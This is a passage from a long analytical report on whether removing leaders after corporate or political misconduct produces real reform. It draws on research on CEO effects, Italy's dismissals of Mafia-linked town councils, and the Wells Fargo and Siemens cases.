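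Chief financial officers mattered more than chief executives in that study. They accounted for 43 percent of the explained variation, and adding them to the equation increased the explained share by 12.2 percentage points. The gap was especially wide for restatements that looked intentional. A board that dismisses the chief executive over false accounts but keeps the chief financial officer may leave the more influential person in place.

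The first study also found that chief executives with more workplace safety violations tended to have more employment and environmental violations. Financial violations didn't follow this pattern, and for some kinds of offense the relationship was negative. A successor with a clean accounting record could therefore still run a company that violates workplace safety rules.

Kutter also studied chief executives' ability, measured by how well they generated revenue from their companies' resources or by how investors valued them. Among companies with at least one violation, a chief executive one standard deviation more able than average had 2.1 percent more violations and 9.4 percent higher penalties. Kutter attributes this to able managers having more profitable uses for the money that compliance would cost. The increase in violations is small, but it suggests that hiring the most able candidate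 isn't a way to reduce them.

There are two main reasons to doubt estimates of this kind. Boards may pick chief executives who share their priorities, so an effect attributed to the chief executive may reflect what the board wanted anyway. Most chief executives also serve for only a few years, so a run of good or bad luck can look like a personal trait. However, Kutter and Weiß got similar results for false accounts when they used only management changes plausibly unrelated to the company's situation, which partly answers the first objection.

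Even if the estimates are right, they show only that chief executives differ. A replacement must be better than the old chief executive to help, and the same board often picks both.

### What improves after a replacement

The evidence is quite different for a higher share price, a better reputation, more accurate accounts and fewer new violations, although people often treat all four as signs of reform.

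The best evidence is on share prices. *Of Scapegoats and Signals* reports that they rose when an outsider took over, though investors may be judging future profits more than future conduct.

Replacing the chief executive may also improve a company's reputation. *Avoiding the Consequences of Repeated Misconduct* (Moore, Stuart and Pozner, 2010), a working paper, compared 141 companies that had restated their accounts once with 141 that had done so repeatedly. Companies that had replaced their chief executive before announcing a restatement faced smaller penalties from outsiders, but only if the successor came from outside the company. The researchers think the departing leader takes away some of the stigma, and that people then see the announcement as part of a cleanup.

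They also found that companies suffered less when they admitted misconduct a second time, perhaps because nobody expected much of them anymore. If both findings are right, hiring an outsider could weaken the pressure to reform, because the company would suffer less from its next admission whether or not anything inside it had changed.

However, the most direct evidence on the quality of accounts links replacing top executives with worse accounts. *Can Management Turnover Restore the Financial Statement Credibility of Restating Firms?* (Dao, Huang and colleagues, 2014) used 1,485 yearly company records with restatements filed in 2004 and 2005. Companies that replaced their chief executive, their chief financial officer or both were more likely to restate their accounts again than companies that kept them. They were also more likely to restate because of an SEC investigation, and to make aggressive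 accounting choices that shift profits from one year to another.

Dao and colleagues traced the later restatements mainly to the new management, rather than to new managers correcting their predecessors' accounts. They suggest that the upheaval distracted new leaders from fixing the accounts, and that investors' high hopes pressured them to show good results. A new chief executive can also record large losses in the first year, blame them on the predecessor, and then report a flattering recovery.

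The study combines changes of chief executive with changes of finance chief, so it can't show which kind of change did the harm. Replacement may still help in some cases. Dao and colleagues cite earlier research in which new managers improved a company's internal controls only if they were much better qualified than the people they replaced.

New violations are the outcome that matters most for reform, but evidence on them is limited. The closest test is *Meet the new boss*, a student thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, which followed companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and smaller US companies, from 2000 to 2024. Like Kutter, it used Violation Tracker. It found no statistically significant difference in how quickly companies committed another violation, whether they had dismissed their chief executive, hired an outsider, or hired someone with ties to a charity.

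The thesis was partly a response to a 2022 study by Connelly and colleagues, which found that successors with a degree from a religious university reduced misconduct. Directors may take such a degree as a sign of moral principles. Boards that look for this sign may already care more about ethics than other boards do, so the degree might not be what reduced misconduct. The thesis suggests that the finding may not apply to successions that follow misconduct.

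A student thesis deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed study, and this one only failed to find an effect, which is weaker than evidence that there is none. But peer-reviewed tests of the same question seem to be scarce, and the closest one, by Dao and colleagues, found a result worse than no improvement.

Kutter's findings and the thesis could both be right, even though they draw on the same database and one found that chief executives matter while the other found that dismissing them doesn't. Successors may resemble the people they replace, or a real benefit may be too small to detect with the number of dismissals available. The comparison may also understate the benefit of replacement, because the companies that dismiss their leaders tend to be the ones in most trouble.

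### Outsiders and insiders

Whether a successor comes from inside or outside the company predicts investors' reactions better than it predicts the company's later behavior. *Are CEO experience and financial expertise associated with financial restatements?* did find more restatements under chief executives with more experience inside the company, and fewer under those with financial expertise. However, insiders with more power over decisions had fewer restatements. The study covered companies in general, and promotions after a scandal may well be different.

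A simple comparison of outsiders and insiders after misconduct is also misleading. According to the University of Florida's account of the 2025 study, boards tend to promote an insider after a personal scandal and recruit an outsider after a financial one. Promoting an insider signals that only one person was at fault, which may well be true after an affair. Outsiders therefore more often inherit a finance department that produced false accounts. If they have more trouble later, the cause could be the problems they inherited.

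### Regression to the mean

Suppose that 1,000 companies never change, and that in any year 800 of them have a 10 percent chance of an offense and the other 200 have a 40 percent chance. These numbers are illustrative, but it is realistic to assume that a minority of companies offend much more than the rest. Moore and colleagues cite a 1980 study of nearly 600 large US corporations in which 38 companies accounted for 52 percent of the violations.

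| | Low-risk companies (10%) | High-risk companies (40%) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Offend this year | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Of those, offend again next year | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Of those, have no offense in the next five years | 47 | 6 | 53 |

About 160 companies offend this year, half of them low-risk and half high-risk. Next year, 40 of them (25 percent) offend again. Offenses fall by three-quarters even though no company has become less likely to offend. This is regression to the mean, which occurs here because the researcher picked companies in a year when they had offended, many of them had been unlucky that year, and their records then returned to normal. If every one of them had dismissed its chief executive in between, someone comparing the two years might credit the dismissals for the drop.

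The 25 percent is still well above the 16 percent for all 1,000 companies, so an earlier offense is some evidence about a company, but much weaker evidence than the before-and-after comparison suggests.

Even with a longer follow-up of five years, a third of the offenders would have no further offense without any reform, and a few of those would still be high-risk companies. To show that replacement produces lasting reform, a study has to find that more than a third of the companies that replaced their leaders avoided another offense, or more than the actual share among similar companies that kept theirs.

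### When boards dismiss leaders in the worst cases

Comparing offenders that dismissed their leaders with offenders that didn't controls for regression to the mean if both groups were equally risky to begin with, but they probably weren't. In *CEO turnover around earnings restatements and fraud*, Land (2010) studied companies that restated their accounts between 1996 and 1999 and found that chief executives were more likely to leave within a year when the restatement was more severe. In a master's thesis, Houdijk found that forced departures were also more likely after non-financial violations when the fines were larger.

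Suppose that 20 percent of the low-risk offenders and 50 percent of the high-risk ones replace their chief executives, and that this has no effect on later conduct. The group with new leaders then contains 16 low-risk and 40 high-risk companies, while the group that kept its leaders contains 64 low-risk and 40 high-risk companies. About 31 percent of the first group and 22 percent of the second will offend again the next year, so replacement looks harmful even though it has no effect in this example.

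If replacing leaders cut every company's risk by a quarter, the companies with new leaders would reoffend at a rate of about 24 percent, still slightly worse than the 22 percent for those that kept their leaders. A researcher who compared only these two rates could miss a substantial benefit.

Regression to the mean makes replacement look better than it is when we compare a company's record before and after, while the selection of the worst cases makes it look worse when we compare companies that replaced their leaders with companies that didn't. We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

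Selection may explain part of what Dao and colleagues found. If the companies that replaced their managers had the weakest accounting systems, they might have restated again whoever was in charge. This is possible even though the new restatements concerned the new managers' own accounts, because new managers work with the old systems and much of the old staff. The same bias could have obscured a benefit of replacement in the Radboud thesis.

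Company size can distort the comparison in the same way. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* found that repeat offenders are much larger than other companies. A company with 200 factories has more places where something can go wrong. Houdijk found some evidence that more visible companies are also more likely to replace their chief executives. Unless a study accounts for size, replacing the chief executive may appear to cause offenses that result from the company's size.

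Land found that companies whose chief executives had left were more likely to face SEC enforcement in the following years. But the SEC can take years to build a case, so an action brought under a new chief executive may well concern accounts from the predecessor's tenure. A study that dates violations by when the penalty was imposed would mistakenly count such a case as repeat misconduct.

Selection can also make replacement look more effective than it is, since the boards that dismiss their chief executives may be the ones most determined to reform. It is hard to know how often this outweighs the selection of the worst cases, and the balance may have shifted over the years. The University of Georgia's *Toxic CEOs* reports that the penalties for chief executives after federal environmental enforcement grew considerably over the period one researcher studied, partly because individual shareholders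 pushed harder to remove them. Results from the 1990s may not hold for boards that now dismiss leaders for less serious misconduct.

Small numbers add to the difficulty. In the example, 56 companies replaced their leaders and 104 didn't. Even if both groups were equally risky and replacement had no effect, chance could easily put their reoffending rates 14 percentage points apart in a given year. If replacement cut the rate from 25 percent to 15 percent, a study this size would usually fail to detect it. Following companies for longer helps, but it also gives other things more time to change.

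Researchers can adjust for what they can observe, such as the size of a fine or restatement, but not for what only the board knows. Companies rarely publish the internal investigation reports that often persuade directors to remove a chief executive. To avoid this problem, researchers need to study removals that didn't depend on how badly each organization had behaved.

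## Natural experiments in which a state removed an entire leadership

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that changes some organizations but not similar ones. Italy has created many of these since 1991 by dismissing town councils that appear to be influenced by the Mafia, a general name for several criminal organizations rooted mainly in the south. The national government removes the mayor, the executive committee and the whole council at once, and sends commissioners to run the town. This is more like a US court placing a union under trusteeship than a company dismissing its chief executive.

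### Why a council dismissal is better evidence than a company dismissal

Company boards decide for themselves whether to dismiss a chief executive, and the companies that do so tend to be the ones in the most trouble. By contrast, Italy's national government decides whether to remove a town council whose politicians have links to the Mafia. *Organized Crime and Economic Growth* (Fenizia and Saggio, 2023) describes the procedure. Evidence of such links goes to the prefect, who represents the interior ministry in the province. The prefect appoints a commission, which has three months to investigate and report. The interior minister then decides whether to remove the council, in consultation with the cabinet, and the president issues the decree.

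The evidence for dismissing a council usually comes from police investigations into something else, and it doesn't have to prove a crime. Part of the case against the council of Bovalino in 2014, for example, was that a Mafia boss had been a guest of honor at the wedding of a politician's close relative. Weak finances and slow public works aren't grounds for dismissal, so if a town's economy grows afterwards, it is unlikely to be because the government picked towns at an economic low point.

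Vittorio Mete's 2009 study of the dismissals found that the national government was no more likely to remove opposition mayors than its own allies, which is some evidence that it did not use the procedure against political opponents. According to *Neutralizing the tentacles of organized crime* (Baraldi, Papagni and Stimolo, 2024), the investigation also stays secret until it ends, so politicians and criminal clans have little chance to change their behavior in anticipation.

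Daniele and Geys (2015), in *Organized Crime, Institutions and Political Quality*, point out that the government fails to detect some infiltrated councils and wrongly dismisses some that were not infiltrated. Both errors make the dismissed towns and the comparison towns more alike, so the studies probably understate the effect of removing a corrupt council. Fenizia and Saggio left out 19 towns where the courts had overturned the dismissal.

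### Jobs and firms after a dismissal

Fenizia and Saggio studied 245 council dismissals between 1991 and 2016. Each time, experienced civil servants from other areas took over the council's full powers until new elections. Fenizia and Saggio say this period lasts 24 to 36 months. Baraldi and colleagues say it lasts 12 to 24 months, and the average in their sample of dismissals since 2010 was 1.37 years (about 16 months).

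The commissioners typically froze new investment projects while they reviewed the town's finances. They canceled contracts, permits and business licenses that seemed to have been obtained illegally or through Mafia connections. They often sent staff for training, because many were poorly qualified and some were uncooperative. Most town employees kept their jobs, although the prefect could suspend or transfer anyone who appeared to have Mafia ties.

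For each dismissed town, the researchers looked for a similar one that had never lost its council. They matched towns on wages, employment, population and mix of industries, and took the comparison town from a different region so that the dismissal wouldn't affect it too. This gave them 211 pairs. They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in the dismissed town) − (change in the comparison town)

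If employment grows by 20 percent in a town whose leaders were dismissed and by 3 percent in its match, the estimated effect is 17 percentage points. The two towns don't have to be the same size, and the comparison towns had about twice as many private-sector employees on average. But the method assumes that both towns would have grown at the same rate without the dismissal. Nobody can check that directly, although the two groups followed similar employment trends in the five years beforehand.

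These are the estimated effects on the dismissed towns:

| | Year of dismissal | Three years later | Nine years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private-sector employment | +1.9% | +7.0% | +16.9% |
| Number of firms | +1.3% | +1.4% | +9.4% |
| Average wage | −0.4% | −1.4% | −4.6% |
| Price of industrial property | +1.0% | +6.6% | +14.4% |

The differences in the first year are small enough to be due to chance. The nine-year estimate for employment is clearly above zero but imprecise, with a 95 percent range of roughly 6 to 28 percent. Average wages fell because many of the new workers took low-paid jobs, while people who already had jobs saw no systematic change in pay. Some of the new jobs might have existed before but gone unreported. But property prices are harder to hide than jobs, so their rise suggests that most of the growth was real.

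Employment began to rise sharply around the third year, when the commissioners typically hand over to a new council. Nearby towns gained as well, so the growth didn't come at their expense. When the researchers matched towns within the same region instead, they found only 163 pairs, and the estimates were smaller and less certain. Gains in neighboring towns would help explain the smaller estimates, because they raise employment in the comparison towns too.

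After matching on economic traits, about 95 percent of the dismissed towns had a high Mafia presence, compared with only 66 percent of the comparison towns. Matching on Mafia presence as well gave about the same results.

### When removing the leaders helped

A change of leadership did little by itself. The Italian government also dismisses councils for reasons unrelated to the Mafia, such as the death of a mayor, the resignation of more than half the council or a failure to pass the budget on time. Fenizia and Saggio matched about 2,300 towns where this had happened. The commissioners had the same powers as those appointed after Mafia dismissals, but employment and the number of firms rose only modestly. By a rough calculation, the switch from local politicians to experienced administrators explains only about 20 percent of the effect of the Mafia dismissals. Extra money doesn't explain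 the rest, because towns whose councils were dismissed received no increase in transfers from the central government.

Most of the benefit therefore came from removing these particular leaders, or from what their removal did to the Mafia. By the same reasoning, a company would gain much less from replacing a chief executive who had little to do with its misconduct.

Growth after a dismissal also depended on who was elected next. Fenizia and Saggio divided the towns by how much the share of newcomers among elected politicians rose at the first election after the dismissal. Neither employment nor the number of firms grew significantly in the half with the smaller rise, where voters brought back more of the old politicians, and all of the measurable growth was in the other half. They take the return of the old politicians as a sign that the Mafia had kept its influence.

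This is a rough measure, because not every returning politician had Mafia ties. The split also depends on who won office after the dismissal, and whatever led some towns to elect newcomers may have helped their economies too. Even so, the comparison suggests that removing leaders achieves little if the same circle returns to power. In a company, that could happen if the board dismissed the chief executive and promoted a close ally.

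Politicians elected after a Mafia dismissal were 13 percentage points more likely to be in office for the first time and were about two years younger on average. The share of women rose by 6 percentage points. Daniele and Geys, who studied more than 1,500 southern towns from 1985 to 2011, found that politicians' average education also rose. The increase was clearest among mayors and aldermen, who have the most influence over policy, and it didn't appear after dismissals for other reasons. Other research that Fenizia and Saggio cite found no change in the kind of people who ran for office, so voters seem to have chosen differently among similar candidates.

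Ties between politics and business weakened too. The share of local politicians who also served as directors or executives of private companies fell by about a third. The dismissed mayors and deputy mayors became about 80 percent less likely to sit on company boards. The number of firms rose by almost 20 percent in construction, waste disposal and other industries prone to Mafia control, with no apparent change in other industries. Companies that had won contracts from the old council tended to shrink, though this estimate is imprecise.

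But the Mafia often came back. The 245 dismissals took place in 194 towns, of which 151 lost their council once, 35 twice and eight three times. So 22 percent of the towns needed at least one more dismissal, even though the first had removed every elected leader. Daniele and Geys report that just under 10 percent of all towns in the four southern regions they studied had ever had a Mafia dismissal, so a town that has lost its council once seems to be at more than twice the usual risk. However, the two figures cover different periods. The police may also watch such towns more closely, while towns whose first dismissal came shortly before 2016 had little time to have a second.

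### The conduct of staff and violence against politicians

Economic growth is only indirect evidence that a town hall has become more honest or works better. In *Shake It Off*, Carreri, Cipullo and colleagues used a similar comparison of matched towns to study the staff. After a dismissal, towns paid their bills sooner and officials were absent less often. The researchers attribute part of the improvement to higher staff turnover, so removing the politicians seems to have improved the staff's work partly because some staff left.

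Baraldi and colleagues examined attacks on local politicians from 2010 to 2019. The most common were arson against cars and town property, and threats by phone or in person, but 28 people were killed. Dismissing a council could have led to more attacks or fewer. A clan that could no longer bribe the council might turn to threats, or it might give up because influencing the council no longer benefited it.

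The second effect seems to have been stronger. Once the commissioners had left, attacks fell by 55 percent overall compared with towns that had kept their councils. The drop was 82 percent in the first year after the election and still averaged 67 percent in the fifth to seventh years. The researchers think the new politicians are the most likely reason, and they found no statistical support for the alternative explanation that the police were paying more attention.

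The argument that dismissals are unrelated to the outcome is weaker for violence than for employment, because attacks on politicians can help trigger an investigation. If the government dismissed councils after unusually violent years, attacks would probably fall even without the dismissals. To avoid this, the researchers excluded towns whose dismissal decree mentioned violence. The attack counts also come from news reports, which miss attacks that nobody made public. A clan has no need to threaten politicians who cooperate willingly, so a town with few attacks may still be under a clan's influence. The decline in politicians' business ties makes cooperation a less likely explanation for the fall in attacks, but doesn't rule it out.

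### Mafia-linked companies under court administrators

When an Italian court finds that a company belongs to a Mafia network, it can seize the company and appoint an administrator, who has to keep it running while cutting its criminal ties. *Essays on the Economics of Organized Crime* (Calamunci, 2019) follows 413 of these companies between 2004 and 2016.

The companies' finances got worse after the administrators arrived. Return on assets, profit as a percentage of everything a company owns, fell by about 4.4 percentage points. Return on investment fell by about 2.4 points, although that estimate is only marginally significant. Debt rose by about 7 percent of assets. The companies also produced less from the same labor and capital. Their average efficiency score fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 1 is the most a company could produce with what it has.

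Successful reform can lower profit. Calamunci describes how Mafia companies hold down labor costs, buy from suppliers on favorable terms, scare off competitors and use connections to win public contracts. Suppose a builder with assets of €10 million earns €600,000 a year, of which €400,000 comes from underpaying workers and keeping rivals away from tenders. Under an honest administrator who runs the business equally well, the company will earn €200,000. Its return on assets will fall from 6 percent to 2 percent, though it has lost only improper income. Similarly, a bank that stops opening accounts its customers didn't ask for will report fewer new accounts.

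But profit also falls when a company is badly run. The administrator may be too cautious, banks may limit credit, and business partners may leave after a police operation. Calamunci and Drago (2020), in *The Economic Impact of Organized Crime Infiltration in the Legal Economy*, consider it very difficult to separate the effect of losing criminal advantages from the effect of weaker management.

A study of 183,302 lawful companies in southern Italy examined what happened after a court administrator took over a Mafia company in the same province and industry. Over the next four years, the lawful companies' earnings relative to assets rose by 2.2 percent and their turnover by 0.7 percent. Because each market contained several hundred companies, their total gain was larger than the seized company's loss. They may have gained because the seized company stopped intimidating them or because it became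 a weaker competitor, but the researchers couldn't tell which.

Calamunci's evidence is weaker than the evidence on towns because it has no comparison group of similar companies that the courts did not seize. Calamunci compares each company before and after its seizure, and uses companies seized in other years to allow for general economic trends. When Calamunci assigned false seizure dates at random 10,000 times, the estimated effects were rarely as large as those found with the actual dates. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but owners who expected the seizure could have caused part of the decline by moving money out beforehand.

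The data also come from financial accounts and cover fewer than five years per company on average. Neither study measured whether the companies obeyed the law under their administrators or whether the Mafia later regained influence over them.

### How much one leader changes a large hospital

Authorities remove one leader much more often than a whole leadership. Some of the best evidence on how replacing one leader can affect a large organization comes from English public hospitals, although most of the hospitals' leadership changes had nothing to do with misconduct. Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, studied 469 hospital chief executives between 2000 and 2013. The hospitals had 4,500 employees on average, and between 12 and 25 percent of the hospitals changed their chief executive in any year.

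Like Kutter's research on company violations, the study relied on people who had moved, here 95 chief executives who had each run two hospitals for at least two years. It found little sign that chief executives made a lasting difference to staffing, waiting times, death rates, infections, finances or staff satisfaction. A hospital might do unusually well on some measure under one chief executive, but that person's next hospital typically didn't. The researchers also compared hospitals that had changed their chief executive with similar ones that hadn't, and reached the same conclusion.

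Hospital boards apparently believed otherwise, since they paid some chief executives persistently more than others. The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was about 12 percent of average pay.

*The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector* (2019), another version of the study, rules out the explanation that the result arose because the best people go to the worst hospitals, where improvement is hardest. A more likely explanation is that chief executives didn't stay long enough, since the median time in a post was three years. The researchers found some evidence that longer tenure and a good fit with the hospital help. They doubt that moving "turnaround" chief executives from hospital to hospital does much good.

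These chief executives also had less freedom than those who run companies. A national body set the pay of doctors, nurses and junior managers, and the government set targets for waiting times and finances. A company's new leader can usually rewrite the bonus plan, so the English results may understate what a new leader could achieve at a company.

In Chile, changing a hospital's chief executive had no effect by itself, but hospitals improved under new chief executives after the government changed how it chose them. Muñoz and Otero (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, studied a reform that introduced open competition for these jobs and raised pay by about 25 percent. Before the reform, 2.6 percent of patients died in the hospital. In the three years after a hospital adopted the reform, that rate fell by about 8 percent.

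Almost all the earlier chief executives were doctors, many without management training. The reform brought in more people who had studied management, and their hospitals accounted for most of the improvement. The few hospitals that reappointed the same chief executive through the new process didn't improve. This suggests the reform worked by finding better managers, rather than by making the existing ones work harder for more money. Muñoz and Otero point out that in England, local boards chose chief executives without strict criteria, which may be why the two countries' results differ.

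An authority that forces out a chief executive may therefore have good reason to set conditions for choosing the successor. With Wells Fargo's directors, the Federal Reserve instead let the company choose the replacements.

### How far the results apply to companies

The towns whose leaders were dismissed had around 15,000 inhabitants on average. In a summary on the economics site VoxEU, the hospital researchers write that giving top managers more control has improved small public organizations such as schools, but that hardly anyone has studied the effect of top managers in large, complex ones. A large bank is probably more like an English hospital than a small Italian town, although its chief executive has more control over pay than a hospital's does.

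The misconduct also has a different source. In the towns, an outside criminal group had gained influence over the leaders, so removing them cut the group's main connection to the local government. Corporate misconduct more often results from sales targets and bonuses that stay in place when leaders are replaced.

Besides removing leaders, Italy gave commissioners with no local ties full power for a year or more. The commissioners canceled suspect contracts, and then voters chose the next leaders. The dismissals for other reasons show that outside administration achieves little by itself, but they can't separate the effect of removing corrupt politicians from the effect of canceling corrupt contracts. In most companies, no outsider takes over in the interim, and the board that oversaw the old chief executive appoints the new one.

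A town that becomes more honest can attract new firms, as the towns whose leaders were dismissed did, but a company that gives up an illegal advantage may lose business. Its owners may then press the new leaders to return to the old methods. The seized Mafia companies couldn't easily return to them while a judge supervised the administrator, but an ordinary company has no such supervision once its settlement ends.

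The economic gains in the towns took about three years to become clear. If companies reform at a similar pace, a typical deferred prosecution agreement would end just as the results began to show.

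## Case histories in which authorities later accepted that a company had reformed

Wells Fargo, Siemens and Bristol-Myers Squibb all removed leaders after serious misconduct, and authorities later accepted that the companies had reformed. Authorities accepted this nine months after the main dismissal at Bristol-Myers Squibb, but took more than nine years at Wells Fargo. Wells Fargo's record is the most useful because the bank changed leaders several times while trying to fix the same problem.

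### Wells Fargo

The sales campaign behind the false accounts began long before John Stumpf lost his job over them. In the late 1990s an earlier chief executive, Richard Kovacevich, launched "Going for Gr-Eight", a campaign to get employees to push customers to hold at least eight of the bank's products. According to the 2025 letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats, employees under pressure to meet their goals eventually created about 3.5 million accounts. Some invented email addresses, such as noname@wellsfargo.com, to enroll customers in online banking. The bank dismissed some of the people who complained.

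When Stumpf left in October 2016, the board promoted Tim Sloan, a longtime executive at the bank. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee concluded that the bank was no closer to complying with its consent orders when Sloan resigned in March 2019 than when his team took over. The bank had too few people who understood risk management, routinely missed deadlines and sent regulators incomplete plans. Sloan's team paid consultants to develop key parts of those plans.

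In February 2018, partway through Sloan's tenure, the Federal Reserve capped the bank's growth and published letters of reprimand to Stumpf, the former lead independent director and the board at the time. The intervention also included the departure of four directors, although Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* points out that the consent order itself didn't require them to leave.

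New directors didn't solve the problem either. The Republican staff found that the board had failed to hold management accountable, and Democratic staff were at least as critical in the House Financial Services Committee's *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020). According to JURIST's *Congressional report* (2020), the Democratic staff also blamed regulators, who had known about the bank's failings for years without telling the public. Representative Maxine Waters, who chaired the committee, called for the board's chair, Elizabeth Duke, and another director, James Quigley, to go. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Two Wells Fargo Board Members Resign in Response to Congressional Pressure* reported that both resigned days before they were due to testify.

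By then Wells Fargo was run by an outsider, Charles Scharf, who became chief executive in October 2019 after an interim chief executive had led the bank for several months. In March 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) said it was "encouraged" by Scharf's leadership but that the bank still had much work ahead, according to regreport.info's *House Financial Services report faults regulators, Wells Fargo for poor response* (2020). Scharf had been in the job for less than five months, so the OCC was praising his intentions more than his results.

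Problems continued under Scharf. During the pandemic, the bank paused mortgage payments for as many as 1,600 customers without their consent, according to the Democrats' letter. In September 2024, almost five years into Scharf's tenure, the OCC found deficiencies in the bank's controls against money laundering, including how it identified customers and reported suspicious activity.

The Federal Reserve nevertheless lifted the cap in June 2025. According to its *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order*, the bank had to adopt its governance and risk plans, put them into practice and complete an independent review of the improvements. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco also did their own checks. The rest of the cease and desist order stayed in force until March 2026, when the Federal Reserve accepted that the improvements had made the bank's risk management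 effective.

The end of the Fed's 2018 enforcement order against Wells Fargo closed the last of 12 enforcement actions from the 2010s, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order*, although the 2024 agreement on money laundering remained. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reported that the bank then had no public consent orders for the first time in at least 15 years.

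### How much the cap, the reviews and the spending explain

The asset cap cost Wells Fargo far more than the fines did. By one measure, it cost the bank about $39 billion in profits, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth*. That is about $5.3 billion a year over the seven years and four months the cap lasted, compared with a profit of $21.3 billion in 2025. American Banker puts the bank's total penalties and compensation over the unauthorized accounts at more than $5 billion, about the cost of one year under the cap.

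The cap kept costing money until the bank met the conditions for lifting it, whereas a company pays a fine once, whether or not it reforms. The cap therefore gave any chief executive a strong reason to finish the work. Even Waters and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wanted the cap restored, called it a valuable tool for focusing the bank's leaders on the underlying problems.

The dates allow a rough comparison between the cap and the change of chief executive.

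| Period | Chief executive | Growth cap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to February 2018 | Insider (Sloan) | No | Incomplete plans and missed deadlines |
| February 2018 to March 2019 | Insider (Sloan) | Yes | Still no closer to complying |
| October 2019 to June 2025 | Outsider (Scharf) | Yes | Conditions for lifting the cap met |
| Since June 2025 | Outsider (Scharf) | No | Last order from the 2010s ended; too early to judge conduct |

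The cap was in place under both men, but only Scharf satisfied the Federal Reserve. This is some evidence that bringing in an outsider mattered. However, Sloan had only 13 months under the cap, and he might also have succeeded with the more than five and a half years that Scharf needed. No outsider ran the bank without the cap before the main repairs were done, so we can't tell whether Scharf would have finished them without it.

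Spending on outside help clearly wasn't enough by itself, since Sloan's team paid for it too. In a note quoted by American Banker, JPMorgan analyst Vivek Juneja expected the end of the order to save money on lawyers, consultants and employees' time, and to free up managers' attention. Those savings would benefit shareholders, but they also mean that some of the effort behind the reform may have depended on the order. The third-party reviews probably did more to show whether the controls worked than to improve them, although having to pass them gave managers a firm target.

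### Objections to lifting the cap

Warren and Waters cited the three recent actions by other regulators and also argued that the old sales pressure was coming back. They pointed to an April 2025 report from the Committee for Better Banks, a group of current and former bank employees that a labor union had set up. In the group's survey, 84 percent of branch workers and 66 percent of all respondents were worried about pressure to meet sales goals. The group also alleged that the bank had encouraged employees who handled misconduct complaints to downgrade them.

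A union-backed group has its own disputes with the bank, and worry about sales goals is not the same as false accounts. But pressure to sell led to the false accounts, so regulators would want to check this warning sign. Warren and Waters also complained that the Federal Reserve had justified its decision in a vague two-page order, and they asked the Fed for five years of examination reports.

Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who had been its vice chair for supervision until earlier that year, took a middle position. In *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination*, Barr (2025) accepted that the bank had met the required standard. He credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision, and warned that all three would have to continue. He doesn't seem to have been inclined to be lenient with banks, since five weeks later, in *Statement on Large Financial Institution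 Rating Framework Proposal*, Barr (2025) opposed a change that he thought would let large banks that aren't well managed be treated as if they were.

His acceptance is therefore some evidence that the improvement was real, but his warning matters because supervision may have become less strict. According to American Banker, most of the 12 enforcement actions ended after the second Trump administration took office, seven of them in less than five months. In 2025 the OCC settled its cases against three former Wells Fargo executives for a total of $150,000, after seeking $18.5 million. The bank may have finished several projects at about the same time, or regulators may have become easier to satisfy. The bank won't have operated without the order for five years until March 2031 at the earliest, so a five-year test of its conduct can't end before then.

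### Siemens

Siemens, a German engineering company, replaced more of its leadership than Wells Fargo did, and much faster. In November 2006 prosecutors raided its offices in Munich over suspected bribery of foreign officials. Between 2001 and 2007 the company paid $805.5 million that it intended at least partly as bribes, according to the Department of Justice's *Department's Sentencing Memorandum*. Managers sometimes signed payment approvals on removable sticky notes so that nobody could later tell who had signed. The compliance, legal, audit and finance departments had all played a significant role in the violations, so replacing only the chief executive would have left the company with internal checks that didn't work.

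Within two years Siemens had replaced nearly all its top leaders, including the chief executive, the chairman of the supervisory board, the general counsel and the heads of audit and compliance. The supervisory board, which appoints the company's managers, hired the new chief executive, Peter Löscher, from outside. The company made these changes without an order from any authority, but it was under investigation at the time and had much to gain from leniency.

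Siemens also expanded its compliance staff to more than 500 people worldwide and required all 450 members of its audit department to reapply for their jobs. It stopped signing new contracts with business consultants, who had often passed on the bribes, until it had reviewed the existing ones. It paid the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers more than $150 million to help install new controls, and teams spent six weeks at each of 56 higher-risk units.

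An amnesty helped to end the concealment. For four months, Siemens promised most employees that it would not dismiss them or sue them for damages if they told investigators the truth about possible bribery. It later considered leniency case by case for senior managers and employees who came forward late. More than 100 people gave information under the two programs, including many who had previously withheld information or misled investigators. The amnesty fits the idea that new leaders have less reason to hide the past, but Siemens also needed to cooperate to reduce its punishment.

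That cooperation reduced the US fine against the parent company to $448.5 million, a third of the $1.35 billion at the bottom of the sentencing range. In 2008, prosecutors called the company's reforms "extraordinary", but no one could yet know whether they would last.

Siemens also had to accept a monitor for four years, and chose the former German finance minister Theo Waigel. His mandate ended with his final report in October 2012, according to Siemens (2019). That June, the ethics council for Norway's government pension fund had advised taking Siemens off its watch list because the risk of corruption was now hardly higher than at comparable companies, according to Etikkrådet's *Tilrådning om å ta Siemens av observasjonslisten* (2012). The council had followed the corruption cases and met with Waigel and the company's compliance officers, according to Backer (2013), in *The Norwegian Sovereign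 Wealth Fund*, so some of its evidence came from people with a stake in its conclusion.

### What the monitor's approval missed at Siemens

Nearly a decade later, the investigative news organization 100Reporters (2021) published evidence that Siemens had left a serious risk in place in China while Waigel was still monitoring the company. State hospitals there often bought medical equipment through resellers. If a reseller charges a hospital much more than it pays Siemens, it can use some of the difference to bribe hospital officials.

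Meng-Lin Liu, a compliance officer in Siemens's Chinese health care business, warned in October 2009 that some resellers were avoiding the usual checks. An internal review in January 2010 noted similar warning signs. But in June 2010 two senior compliance officers signed a memo saying the checks didn't apply to three of the four types of reseller deal. They acknowledged in a footnote that a reseller and a hospital might "make other dealings under the table". Liu later lost his job and sued, alleging retaliation. Siemens denied firing him and said he left by mutual agreement.

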